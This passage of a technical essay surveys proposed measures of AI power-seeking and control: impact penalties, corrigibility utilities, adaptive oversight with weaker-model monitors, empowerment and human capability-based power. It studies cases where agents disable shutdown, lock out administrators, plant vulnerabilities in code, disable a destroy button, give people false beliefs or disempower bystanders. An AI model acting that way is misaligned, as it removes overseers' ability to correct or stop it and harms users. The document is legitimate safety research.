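Finally, λ is hard to set. Turner and colleagues suggest that a designer can start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the useful range can be so narrow that lowering λ by a fixed step skips it, turning an agent that does nothing into one that is unsafe. The gridworld experiments suggest that the range has an upper limit, since no agent with λ above 1 finished its task by reaching the goal. Reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced every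 auxiliary value to zero, so the scaled penalty was exactly 1 and the combined reward was 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1.

### A price or a limit

An agent will still take a penalized action if the task reward is large enough. Suppose the agent in the shutdown example earns 1 per step in A2, so that disabling the shutdown brings it a task reward worth 8.1. With λ at 0.67, the gridworld setting, the penalty for disabling is about 2.5, and choosing A2 adds about 0.4 if the agent could also wait at H. Together these are less than 8.1, so the agent disables the shutdown. With γ at 0.99, the reward is worth 98, but the penalty for disabling rises only to about 2.7 because SCALE grows along with the unscaled penalty.

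The gridworld agents did not have this incentive because they earned a single reward of 1. When Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli let the agent keep earning reward after it reached the goal, they multiplied the task reward by 1 − γ to compensate. In the example, this correction lowers the reward for disabling to 0.81 at γ = 0.9, so the agent accepts the shutdown.

A hard bound would instead forbid any action with a scaled penalty above, say, 2, whatever the task reward. This suits a verifier much better, because checking the bound requires only the auxiliary rewards and a dynamics model. Predicting what an agent will do under a penalty also requires the task reward, which AUP's designers assumed might be wrong.

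Krakovna and colleagues preferred a penalty because bounds are inflexible. A rule against irreversible changes would stop an agent from breaking eggs to make an omelette, even if someone wanted one. A bound on the size of the change is less strict, but the designer still has to find a number that allows breaking eggs and forbids breaking a vase. In the gridworlds where reaching a goal cell ended the episode, any bound below 1 would have stopped the agent from finishing its task. Lindner and colleagues note that for a given problem, the penalty weight λ corresponds to some implied constraint, so the two approaches can select the same behaviour, but the correspondence shifts when the task reward changes. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* applies the constraint first, and the agent then chooses among the acceptable actions according to its own objective.

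### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, keeps the penalty but limits what can outweigh it. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five utilities, which reward, from highest weight to lowest, waiting for a person's approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding impact, and doing the task. The task reward can't exceed a fixed bound B, and the weights are far enough apart that no task reward can make up for violating any of the other four.

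The fourth utility is a version of AUP for an agent that can't see the full state. It averages, over the auxiliary utilities, how much the expected value of each changes between the agent's current beliefs and its predicted beliefs after acting. Unlike the original penalty, it compares the auxiliary utilities of states rather than what the agent could achieve from them, unless the designer builds that in, and its baseline is a world that stays as it is. With the four rewards of the shutdown example, the penalty for disabling is zero, because H is not one of the four rewarded states, while the penalty for accepting the shutdown is 1/4. Any protection against disabling therefore has to come from the utilities ranked above this one.

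Nayebi's first theorem covers a single round of an "off-switch game", in which the agent can act, wait for approval or shut itself down. If the weights are far enough apart, every optimal policy waits for approval, preserves the switch, tells the truth and takes the action with the least impact. A second theorem allows for learned utilities and imperfect planning, and shows that the chance of failure is at most a multiple of the total error. But it assumes that the error in the agent's utility stays within a limit for every possible history, which no finite test set can establish.

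The theorem for many rounds has a more serious problem. It requires the margin protecting the impact term to exceed 2B_max·γ/(1 − γ), where B_max is the sum of the first four weights plus B times the fifth. The margin is smaller than the fourth weight, and B_max is more than four times that weight, so the condition can hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is below 1, which means γ is below 1/9. At that level, an agent values a reward two steps away at less than 1/81 of a reward now. Widening the gaps between the weights does not help, because the same weights appear in B_max. The bound also multiplies the error by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of rounds, and over ten rounds with γ below 1/9 that factor exceeds 400 million. The single-round result still holds, but we can conclude almost nothing from the many-round theorem about agents that plan ahead. Nayebi separately proves limits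 on which agents any program can check.

### Adjusting the penalty from observed violations

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, take a different route and adjust λ while the agent is running. They replace the auxiliary values with scores from any set of overseers, which can be smaller language models. An action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious baseline action. After each action the system observes a loss between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

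λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η × (loss_t − α)

Here α is the violation rate the operator will accept and η is the step size. A violation raises λ, and a safe action lowers it slightly.

After n actions, the average loss is guaranteed to be at most α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n, where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight at which the agent always takes the baseline action. This follows because the total excess of losses over the target α equals the total rise in λ divided by η, and λ can't rise much past λ̄, since the baseline action is assumed to cause no loss. The bound holds however situations arise, even if an adversary chooses them. But it can take many actions to become useful. With λ₀ = 0, η = 0.3 and λ̄ = 3, the extra term is still 3.7 percentage points after 300 actions.

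In practice the rates were close to their targets. Overman and Bayati gave a coding agent 300 real software issues and, about half the time, secretly told it to plant a vulnerability in its most thorough patch. A weaker model reviewed each patch ten times, each time with a random sample of the project's files. With a target of 5 percent, the system deployed a vulnerable patch in 5.0 percent of cases and solved 14.3 percent of the issues. Always choosing the most thorough patch deployed a vulnerability in 55 percent of cases and solved 29 percent of the issues, while always choosing the baseline patch deployed none and solved 12 percent. The system therefore avoided most of the vulnerabilities but also lost most of the extra solutions that the thorough patches provided.

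They also compared the method with fixed-λ AUP in a gridworld where the number of animals in the agent's path varied with the seasons. In winter, the fixed penalty made the agent wait up to 33 steps at a time, while the adjusted penalty let it explore almost twice as many cells but led to more harm to animals.

The theorem bounds the rate of observed violations, not attainable utility or any other form of power. It would still hold if every action except the baseline had the same penalty, because raising λ would still force the agent back to the baseline. The system also has to observe a violation before it becomes more cautious. Overman and Bayati say the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. If the server that stores λ were taken over, the system might not record any losses after that.

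## How does empowerment measure influence without naming any goals?

Unlike POWER and attainable utility, empowerment needs no goals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as a general-purpose drive that might explain how animals behave when they have no specific goal. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) review the work that followed in *Empowerment*. Empowerment treats an agent's actions as messages sent into the world and its later observations as messages received, and measures how much information could get through.

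### Mutual information and channel capacity

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If an outcome takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is:

entropy = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A certain outcome has an entropy of 0, a fair coin 1 bit, and four equally likely outcomes 2 bits. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the entropy of another:

I(action; outcome) = entropy(outcome) − entropy(outcome, given the action)

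This quantity depends on how often the agent takes each action. An agent that always does the same thing conveys nothing, however many buttons it has. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the largest value over all possible action probabilities. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later observations:

empowerment(s) = max over action probabilities of I(action; outcome), starting from state s

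For n-step empowerment, each "action" is a sequence of n actions. Because empowerment is a maximum, it depends on what the agent could do, so a passive agent and an ambitious one in the same position have the same empowerment. The probabilities must also be causal, meaning they describe what happens when someone sets the action by hand. A fire alarm's ringing is correlated with later smoke damage, but setting off the alarm by hand does not affect the damage.

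In a deterministic world, knowing the action leaves no uncertainty, so the second entropy is zero. The first is largest when every reachable outcome is equally likely, and empowerment is then log₂ of the number of distinguishable outcomes within reach. For the shutdown example, this gives:

| State | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| D (shut down) | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| H (hub) | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
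| S (start) | 1 bit | 2 bits |

The states rank in the same order as when we counted them, so disabling the shutdown again looks like a gain at one step and a loss at two. But the logarithm makes thresholds easier to set for empowerment than for POWER, because going from 99 permanent endings to 999 adds 3.3 bits of empowerment but barely changes POWER.

Noise lowers empowerment. Suppose an agent has two buttons with different intended outcomes, and each button produces the other's outcome 10 percent of the time. If the agent presses them equally often, the outcome has 1 bit of entropy. Given which button it pressed, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so empowerment is 0.53 bits. If the buttons misfired half the time, empowerment would be 0.

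*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) computes empowerment for a simulated taxi that drives around a five-by-five grid, sometimes slipping in a random direction, and can pick up and drop off a passenger. The taxi's three-step empowerment ranges from the equivalent of about 5 distinct outcomes to about 16. It is lower in the corners than in the middle, and it rises near a waiting passenger, because picking the passenger up is one more change the taxi can make. The calculation uses only the transition probabilities, with no reward for delivering the passenger.

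### Computing the capacity

With noise, the best action probabilities are usually not obvious. The standard way to find them is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm:

1. Give every action the same probability.
2. Work out how likely each outcome is overall under these probabilities.
3. For each action a, compute how far its outcomes stand out from that overall mix: d(a) = Σ p(outcome | a) × log₂[ p(outcome | a) / p(outcome) ].
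4. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the average of d(a), weighted by the action probabilities, barely changes. That average is the estimate of empowerment.

Suppose that disabling the shutdown at S works only half the time, and consider one step. If the agent chooses each action with equal probability, it ends up at H a quarter of the time. Doing nothing has a d of 0.415 and disabling has a d of 0.208, so the first estimate is 0.311 bits. Step 4 then lowers the probability of disabling from 0.5 to 0.464 because its outcome is less reliable. Further rounds bring it to 0.4, where both actions have a d of 0.322 bits, which is the agent's empowerment.

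*A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya, 2019) gives the rate of convergence as 1/N after N rounds. The starting probabilities can be unequal, but none can be zero, because multiplying zero by anything gives zero.

Jung and colleagues explain why measuring empowerment requires maximising over the agent's action probabilities instead of letting it act at random. Suppose 99 of 100 actions lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent picks uniformly, its action carries only 0.08 bits of information about the outcome, which suggests almost no influence. But the agent can choose freely between the two states, so its empowerment is 1 bit. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds this value in one round by giving half the probability to the last action and splitting the other half among the 99.

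The gap can widen as the horizon gets longer. In another of their examples, an agent has two actions that lead to different states, one of which is a trap it can't leave. Most long sequences of actions end in the trap. After five steps, random sequences carry information equivalent to 1.14 distinct outcomes, while the capacity stays at 2. Underestimating power is the wrong kind of error for a safety check, since an agent with thousands of useless commands and one that opens the administrator's account would look almost powerless. Neural network estimates based on an agent's logs have a similar weakness, because the logs contain only what the agent chose to do.

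### Horizon, sensor and feedback

The designer still has to make several choices, and each can change the result a great deal.

Empowerment depends on the horizon, the number of steps over which it is measured. Salge and colleagues describe a maze of 100 cells in which the agent can move in four directions or stay put. At five steps, empowerment runs from 3.46 bits in the most cramped cell, from which the agent can reach 11 cells, to 5.52 bits in the best connected, from which it can reach 46. At 100 steps, the agent can reach every cell from every other, so every cell has the same 6.64 bits. At one step, an agent in an open field has the same empowerment as one in a locked room whose walls are just over a step away. Horizons this long or this short would not help a verifier tell a dangerous position from a harmless one.

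Empowerment excludes anything beyond its horizon. In the long corridor that leads to a hub like H, five-step empowerment is 0 until the agent is four steps from the hub, and then it jumps to 1.58 bits. A limit on change per step would catch that jump, but it would miss the rise in a far-sighted agent's POWER, which is too gradual. A longer horizon would make the jump come earlier, but it takes far more computation. With five actions, there are 3,125 five-step sequences and almost ten million ten-step sequences. Salge and colleagues describe a shortcut that keeps only the sequences that contribute most. Dropping sequences can lower the calculated capacity but not raise it, so the shortcut can't establish an upper bound on empowerment.

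The sensor determines which outcomes count as different. In a grid with a box the agent can push, empowerment is highest near the box if the agent can see it. If the agent can't see the box, the box doesn't affect empowerment, although the agent can still push it. Likewise, if the sensor in the shutdown example registers only whether the machine is running, H drops to 0 bits, the same as D. A sensor that records every action gives all positions the same empowerment. A safety engineer would do better to define outcomes by what matters to the people affected than by what the agent observes, but that takes some of the same judgement as choosing goals.

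Most published calculations also assume that the agent commits to its whole sequence of actions in advance. This open-loop assumption can greatly understate the agent's influence. For example, suppose a door has a keypad that displays 0 or 1 at random, and the door opens if the agent enters the same digit. An agent that commits beforehand opens the door half the time whichever digit it picks, so its empowerment over the door is 0. An agent that reads the display first can choose whether the door opens, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

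Closed-loop empowerment allows for such reactions. Its usual basis is directed information, which adds up, step by step, what the actions so far reveal about the next observation beyond what earlier observations already revealed:

directed information = Σₜ I(actions up to step t; observation t, given the earlier observations)

With feedback, the maximum runs over rules for reacting to observations. Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios and to require much more computation. It may make little difference in mazes, but a software agent reads the result of each command before it issues the next, so it could have full control of the door and still stay below a ceiling on open-loop empowerment.

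Continuous systems such as robot arms raise a different difficulty. If an agent could set a push to any strength and observe the exact result, it could convey unlimited information in the decimal places of a single push. The model therefore has to include noise and a limit on the strength of the actions. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, treat the effects of small pushes as linear and the noise as Gaussian. For a single push and a single measurement, the capacity has a simple formula:

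empowerment = ½ log₂(1 + g²P/σ²)

Here g is how strongly the push moves the measured quantity, P is the limit on the average squared push, and σ² is the variance of the noise. If g²P/σ² is 15, empowerment is 2 bits. With several independent directions of influence, water-filling divides the limit P among them and favours those where the agent has most effect. The formula is quick to evaluate, but the result depends partly on the chosen noise level, and halving σ in this example adds almost a bit. A linear model of small pushes can also miss a switch that flips only when the agent pushes hard.

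### Penalising an AI's empowerment

Researchers have mostly built agents that maximise their own empowerment, because such agents avoid walls, pick up keys and balance poles without any reward for doing so. Some researchers instead have the machine raise the empowerment of another agent or a person. Maximising one's own empowerment can come at the expense of others. When Shah and colleagues linked two simulated pendulums and had each maximise its own empowerment, the pendulums cooperated if they were about equally strong, and otherwise one dominated the other.

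*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) considers the opposite approach, penalising an agent for having empowerment. A cleaning robot would then have a reason not to carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it never meant to spill any. This is close to the purpose of a specification against power-seeking, since it targets dangerous positions before any harm occurs. However, the same paper explains why the idea fails as it stands.

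Empowerment counts the alternatives an agent can choose between, regardless of how much they differ. A button that cuts the electricity to a million homes gives an agent 1 bit of empowerment, and so does the switch on a desk lamp. Recording the outcome in more detail doesn't change this, because the button still produces only two outcomes. Attainable utility can reflect the difference if the designer includes an auxiliary reward for homes with power.

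An agent can also have high empowerment even if its actions have no important effects. If someone in the room writes down everything it does, every sequence of actions leads to a different page of notes, so empowerment is as high as it can be. Leaving the notes out of the outcomes fixes this, but again requires somebody to decide what matters.

The worst problem is that penalizing empowerment gives an agent an incentive to smash a vase, because losing the option of smashing it later lowers the agent's empowerment. The shutdown example has a more serious version of this problem. Every permanent ending has an empowerment of 0, so if A1 is a state in which the agent has locked the administrators out for good, the penalty there is the same as at D. (POWER also gives the two states the same value.) A ceiling below 1.58 bits would at least stop the agent from passing through H on the way to A1,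 but at a two-step horizon it would also exclude S.

Turner and colleagues rejected the proposal when they introduced AUP, arguing that empowerment is too sensitive to how the designer encodes the actions. This objection is only partly right. Bundling actions can change empowerment, although duplicating them does not, as the example with 99 equivalent actions shows. If one script can both disable the shutdown and pick an ending, S has 2 bits of empowerment at one step instead of 1 bit. A horizon measured in actions is therefore close to meaningless for agents that write their own scripts, and a horizon in seconds or basic machine operations would be safer.

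Other researchers have looked for a narrower penalty. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) mentions minimising only the irreversible part of empowerment, presumably so that an agent is penalised for breaking the vase but not for being able to break it. Krakovna and colleagues considered penalising any fall in empowerment below a baseline, and concluded that this would miss some side effects. For example, an action that destroyed A3 and opened up a new ending, A4, would leave H at 1.58 bits, whereas AUP would register both the loss and the gain.

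### Equal empowerment, unequal control

In *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, Turner (2019) argues that empowerment sometimes fails even as a description of an agent's control. One objection is that the horizon is arbitrary and doesn't account for the agent's discount rate. POWER has a similar problem, since its discount rate γ is also a choice and can reverse the ranking of S and H. But POWER converges as γ approaches 1, while empowerment may never converge as the horizon grows.

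Empowerment may not converge as the number of steps grows. For example, a robot at a dock can go to either of two shelves, and from each shelf it must return to the dock. Its empowerment at the dock is 1 bit for any odd number of steps, because it could end at either shelf, and 0 for any even number, because it must end at the dock. POWER under independent uniform rewards does converge, to 7/12, as the discount factor γ approaches 1. An average of empowerment over all horizons, with weights that shrink by a factor of γ per step, would also converge in that limit, to half a bit.

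Averaging empowerment over horizons doesn't resolve Turner's other counterexample. A courier passes through one of two towns on the first day and settles in one of two cities on the second. In one country, each town has a road to a different city, so choosing the town fixes the city. In another, each town has roads to both cities, so the courier can choose the town and the city independently. The courier's empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon in both countries. At γ = 0.5, however, POWER is 0.62 in the first country and 0.67 in the second. This difference disappears for a perfectly far-sighted courier, who cares only about the city and has a POWER of 2/3 in both countries.

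A later version of Turner's paper suggests fixing this by measuring the capacity from actions to the whole path of states instead of the final state. The courier then has 1 bit in the first country and 2 bits in the second, as it should. For the shuttling robot, the number of paths would double with every return trip, so the paper limits the measure to stationary policies, which always take the same action in the same state. The robot then has two paths, and so 1 bit, at every horizon. A finite model has finitely many stationary policies. If the model is also deterministic, the number of different paths can't fall as the horizon grows and can't exceed the number of policies, so the capacity always converges to a limit.

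Leibfried and colleagues define a quantity that also passes both tests, though they designed it to help agents learn. It adds up one-step empowerment along the agent's path, discounted by γ, and they prove that each state has a unique value. The courier has 1 bit in the first country and 1 + γ bits in the second.

So the counterexamples don't rule out empowerment. Turner still judges POWER the better measure in his thesis, and counting paths creates a problem that supports him. Suppose an agent is locked in a room with a lamp that it can switch on or off at every step. Its empowerment is 1 bit if we count final states, less than at H, where an agent chooses among three permanent ways of running a hospital's servers. With the sum that Leibfried and colleagues use, the lamp gives 10 bits at γ = 0.9 and H gives 1.58, because the agent with the lamp can keep flicking the switch forever, while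 an agent at H makes one lasting choice. If the agent is limited to stationary policies, the lamp can stay off, stay on or alternate, which gives 1.58 bits, the same as H. POWER rates the lamp lower than H, at 2/3 against 3/4, because alternating is a dominated option.

Three lamps that the agent can set in any pattern at each step score higher than H even when only final states are counted, with 3 bits, and they also have higher POWER, at 8/9. Under stationary policies, the lamps allow 95,901 different paths, or about 16.5 bits. A designer could merge the paths that nobody has a reason to tell apart, but identifying them requires knowing what people care about.

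## Do the measures agree, and should the limit apply to the AI's power or to humans' power?

The measures so far describe what an AI system could do. Setting a minimum for the power that people keep requires a different calculation, because what people can do depends on how the AI behaves as well as on what it could do.

Adding an operator to the shutdown example shows the difference. Before the agent leaves S, the operator tells it which of the four endings to bring about. An obedient agent complies, while a wilful agent ignores the instruction and always ends up in A2. The two agents have the same options, so they have the same POWER and empowerment. But the operator can get any of the four endings from the obedient agent and only A2 from the wilful one.

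### Counting the goals a person could attain

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose capability-based power, a measure that reflects how many goals a person could attain. They object that empowerment has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals. They also don't want the AI to have to work out what each person wants, because people's goals change and often can't be identified from their behaviour.

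A goal here is a set of states, the ones in which the person would have what they want. The designer supplies a goal family, which lists the goals that a person might have. For each goal g, the attainment probability C(s, g) is the chance that the person would reach g from state s if they pursued it, with a discount γ for delay:

C(s, g) = 1 if s is in g, and otherwise γ × E[ C(s′, g) ], where s′ is the next state

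In a final state outside g, it is 0. The expectation assumes that the AI follows its own policy, which doesn't depend on g, and that the person acts according to a model of how someone with goal g behaves. The person's power adds up these probabilities, each raised to an exponent ζ:

individual power(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ, summed over the goal family

Take the four endings as the operator's goals and ignore discounting. With the obedient agent, the operator has log₂ 4 = 2 bits at S. With the wilful agent, only A2 is attainable, which gives 0 bits. If the obedient agent misunderstands one instruction in ten, each goal has a probability of 0.9, and with ζ = 2 the operator has 1.70 bits. (Heitzig and Potham also require every state to belong to some goal, so that the measure can't go below zero. The example leaves out S and H, where the machine never stays.)

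The exponent ζ has to be above 1 if reliable choices are to count for more than unreliable ones. With ζ = 1, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, and so is a choice between two coin tosses that together have four possible outcomes. With ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham favour, the first choice is still worth 1 bit but the second is worth 0 bits. Their other axioms include that adding an unattainable goal changes nothing and that power over two unrelated matters adds up. Together, these axioms require the power law and the logarithm. They don't fully determine the attainment probability, so Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest form that fits.

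The model of human behaviour can reverse which of two situations is rated as giving a person more power. Suppose a person chooses from a menu where each option leads to a different goal, and picks the right option e² times as often as any particular wrong one. With six options, the person picks correctly about 60 percent of the time and has 1.09 bits of power. With 20 options, they pick correctly only 28 percent of the time and have 0.65 bits. Empowerment rises from 2.58 bits to 4.32 because it ignores mistakes.

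### What an AI that raised this power would do

Heitzig and Potham mainly want the AI to maximise people's power, summed over everyone affected and over time. Partly because the measure will probably miss something important, they make the maximisation soft, so the AI favours better actions but doesn't always take the best one. They also mention using the measure as a constraint, for example by requiring that people's power never fall below its starting value.

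*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) tested an earlier version in a small grid, where a locked door stood between a simulated person and the square the person wanted to reach. The AI didn't know about that goal and treated every open square as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one grid with one simulated person.

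The 2026 paper also calculates how the AI would behave if a person gave the wrong order, or wrongly confirmed or rejected one, 10 percent of the time. With γ = 0.99, the AI would ask for one confirmation before obeying, which raises the attainment probability from 0.89 to 0.96. A second confirmation would lower it slightly.

When Heitzig and Potham gave the AI control over its own pause button and destroy button, it usually kept the pause button working but disabled the destroy button, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. The AI might also gain more power than the people it helps, such as by making discoveries that only it can understand, and it might give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs helped them coordinate. Heitzig and Potham note that the AI does these things only when they raise human power as the two measure it, and they leave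 open whether this behavior is undesirable. Disabling the destroy button seems a serious problem for someone who wants the AI to accept a shutdown.

The earlier version also complicates verification, because it models people as expecting the worst action that the AI has not publicly ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption to encourage the AI to make binding commitments, not because it was realistic. It may be sensible in a training objective, but setting a minimum for people's actual power requires a model that predicts what people will do.

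### Raising human empowerment

Other researchers have applied the information-theoretic measure to the person. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) rewards an assistant for increasing a person's empowerment, which it approximates by the spread of final states that random behaviour would reach. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) replaces random behaviour with the person's actual policy and measures how much information the person's actions carry about later states under that policy. This quantity, called effective empowerment, can't exceed true empowerment, and an underestimate is safer for enforcing a minimum on human power than a maximum on an AI's.

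Myers and colleagues also connect effective empowerment to reward, assuming that a person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states, that every state is reachable, and that the person chooses better actions more often. For a γ close enough to 1, the square root of effective empowerment is then at most a constant times the person's average reward. Raising effective empowerment therefore raises the guaranteed minimum of that average reward.

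Myers and colleagues tested an assistant that moved blocks out of the way of a simulated person walking to a goal. With two blocks, the new method and the older one did about equally well. With more blocks, the older method did worse than acting at random. They also used a cooking game, in which a program trained to imitate human players stood in for the person. In a cramped kitchen, the new method scored 91, random behaviour 69, and the older method 5. Myers and colleagues warn that empowerment can conflict with what people want. For example, a couple who have a child can travel to fewer places, but an assistant should not try to stop them from having one.

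*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to coding assistants. The assistant learns to write the predictable part of a program and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. To prepare the training data, a language model reads code someone has already written and finds the longest continuation whose total improbability stays below a threshold. The assistant then learns to produce that continuation.

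In a study with 18 programmers, 78 percent said they would rather use this assistant than an untrained model limited to 20 tokens, or word fragments, per suggestion. They accepted 8.1 percent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 percent of the other model's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. These are good results for an assistant, but the method doesn't measure how much power programmers have. It estimates an upper bound on the empowerment a programmer would get from typing a piece of text, so that the assistant can write the text for which this bound is low. Setting a floor on programmers' power would require a lower bound on the power they have left.

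### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant that empowers its user can take power from someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, put a user, a bystander and an assistant in five-by-five grids with boxes and walls. They trained the assistant either to raise the user's effective empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of layouts, out of 100 per row, in which the bystander had less effective empowerment than if the assistant had acted at random.

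| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant got in the bystander's way without any incentive to harm anyone. In one layout, it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal. In another, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant didn't move it because freeing the bystander never helped the user. The second case counts as a loss only because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box, so the result depends on the baseline here too.

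Yang and colleagues then tried maximising the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the first kind of assistant had disempowered the bystander, the joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly.

A sum also allows a large gain for one person to outweigh a total loss for another. Heitzig and Potham designed their aggregate to prevent this:

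aggregate power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × individual power), summed over people

With ξ = 1, if two people each have 1 bit of power and one drops to 0, no increase in the other's power can make up for the loss. This protects a bystander's last remaining choice if the designer has included the bystander in the list of people.

### How attainment and empowerment are related

Capability-based power and empowerment are both in bits, but they can differ widely. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) connect them through a third quantity, goal revelation. This is the number of bits that an observer who watches what happens would learn, on average, about which goal the person was pursuing. If N goals are equally likely beforehand, it can't exceed log₂ N. They prove that:

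floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ information carried by the person's actual actions ≤ empowerment

Empowerment here means closed-loop empowerment, with the whole path of states as the outcome. Intuitively, one upper limit holds because a goal affects the world only through what the person does, so events can't reveal more about the goal than the person's actions convey. The other holds because empowerment is the maximum over all possible behaviour, so it is at least as large as whatever the person's actual behaviour conveys.

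The floor comes from Fano's inequality, which limits how uncertain someone can be, given how often they guess correctly. Suppose that no course of events satisfies two goals at once, and that the observer guesses that the person was pursuing whichever goal came about. This guess is right whenever the person succeeds, so it is usually right if the person usually succeeds. The observer may still be unsure whether the guess is right and, if it is wrong, which other goal the person had. Fano's inequality caps this uncertainty, and subtracting the cap from log₂ N gives the least that the observer must have learned.

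If the person attains each of two goals 90 percent of the time and ζ = 1, the remaining uncertainty is at most 0.47 bits, so goal revelation is at least 0.53 bits. With ζ = 2, the formula in effect treats the success rate as 81 percent, and this lower bound drops to 0.30 bits. The lower bound, which is derived from individual power, cannot exceed empowerment, but individual power itself can.

### Two cases where the reverse fails

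A person can have high empowerment and still be unable to attain any of their goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a person with four goals, each to enter a different room, and three steps in which to act. An assistant can make either the doors or a board of seven switches work. With the board, the person has eight distinguishable actions at each step, flipping one of the seven switches or waiting, so empowerment is 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. With the doors, the person can enter one of four rooms at one of three times, or never enter, which gives 13 possible paths and log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore choose the board, although the person then couldn't enter any of the rooms.

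Measuring only the final state wouldn't help, because the board can end in 64 patterns (6 bits) and the person in only five places (2.32 bits). The example doesn't contradict the theorem of Myers and colleagues, which assumes that goals are spread evenly over all states, and therefore that somebody cares about every pattern of switches.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues extend the warning to assistants that use effective empowerment. In this case, though, effective empowerment would favour the doors, because a person who keeps trying the locked doors has no effect on anything, so their actions carry no information. The problem would return if the person flipped switches at random.

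Goal revelation has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't measure whether the person succeeds. Suppose a person has two possible goals and an interface that delivers the intended one 90 percent of the time and otherwise fails in the same way for both. An observer who sees the outcome learns 0.9 bits about the person's goal. If the connections were swapped so that asking for either goal delivered the other, the observer could still infer the goal from the outcome and would learn the same 0.9 bits, but the person would never succeed.

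| Interface | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining each goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches work, doors don't | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| Doors work, switches don't | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 100% |
| Two goals, correct connections | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits | 90% |
| Two goals, swapped connections | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits | 0% |

The result in the last row holds only if the person never notices the swap. A person who noticed could ask for the opposite of what they wanted and again succeed 90 percent of the time. Empowerment measures what they could do once they understood the interface, while attainment measures what the model predicts they would do now. A floor on attainment is therefore only as reliable as the model of how people behave and learn.

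### Agreement in random environments

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments of 50 states each, rather than in designed counterexamples. In every state, the person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, each of which was also a goal. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. The predicted order held in all 50,000 states.

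The same state, out of 50, scored highest on both empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8 percent of environments, and on both goal revelation and the floor in 41.8 percent. Random picks would agree 2 percent of the time, so this is substantial agreement. The state with the highest floor also ranked, on average, at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. But these environments favour agreement, because every outcome is something the person might want and nobody has swapped any connections. Agreement also fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew. I expect the measures to diverge more in a real deployment, where a person can affect many things they don't care about.

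### A statistic from interaction logs

Attainment probabilities are hypothetical, since they describe how a person would fare with goals the person may not have. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive a second lower bound on goal revelation from two quantities that an operator can estimate from logs. One is p, the share of sessions in which users attain the goal they were pursuing. The other is q, the average share of all goals in the family that a session satisfies, intended or not, which is the success rate to expect by chance:

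goal revelation ≥ p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This version allows goals to overlap. Suppose there are ten goals, the average session satisfies two of them, and users succeed 80 percent of the time. Then p is 0.8, q is 0.2, and the bound is 1.2 bits. If users succeed only 20 percent of the time, they do no better than chance and the bound is 0. But if they never succeed while sessions still satisfy two other goals, the bound rises to 0.32 bits. An operator who tracked only the bound could mistake a system that thwarts its users for a slight improvement, so the operator needs to track p as well.

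The logs must also record what each user was trying to do. If users stop asking for something because the system never provides it, that goal disappears from the logs and p may go up. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the statistic for monitoring but not for training, because a measurement becomes unreliable when the system is rewarded for it.

### What each limit would miss

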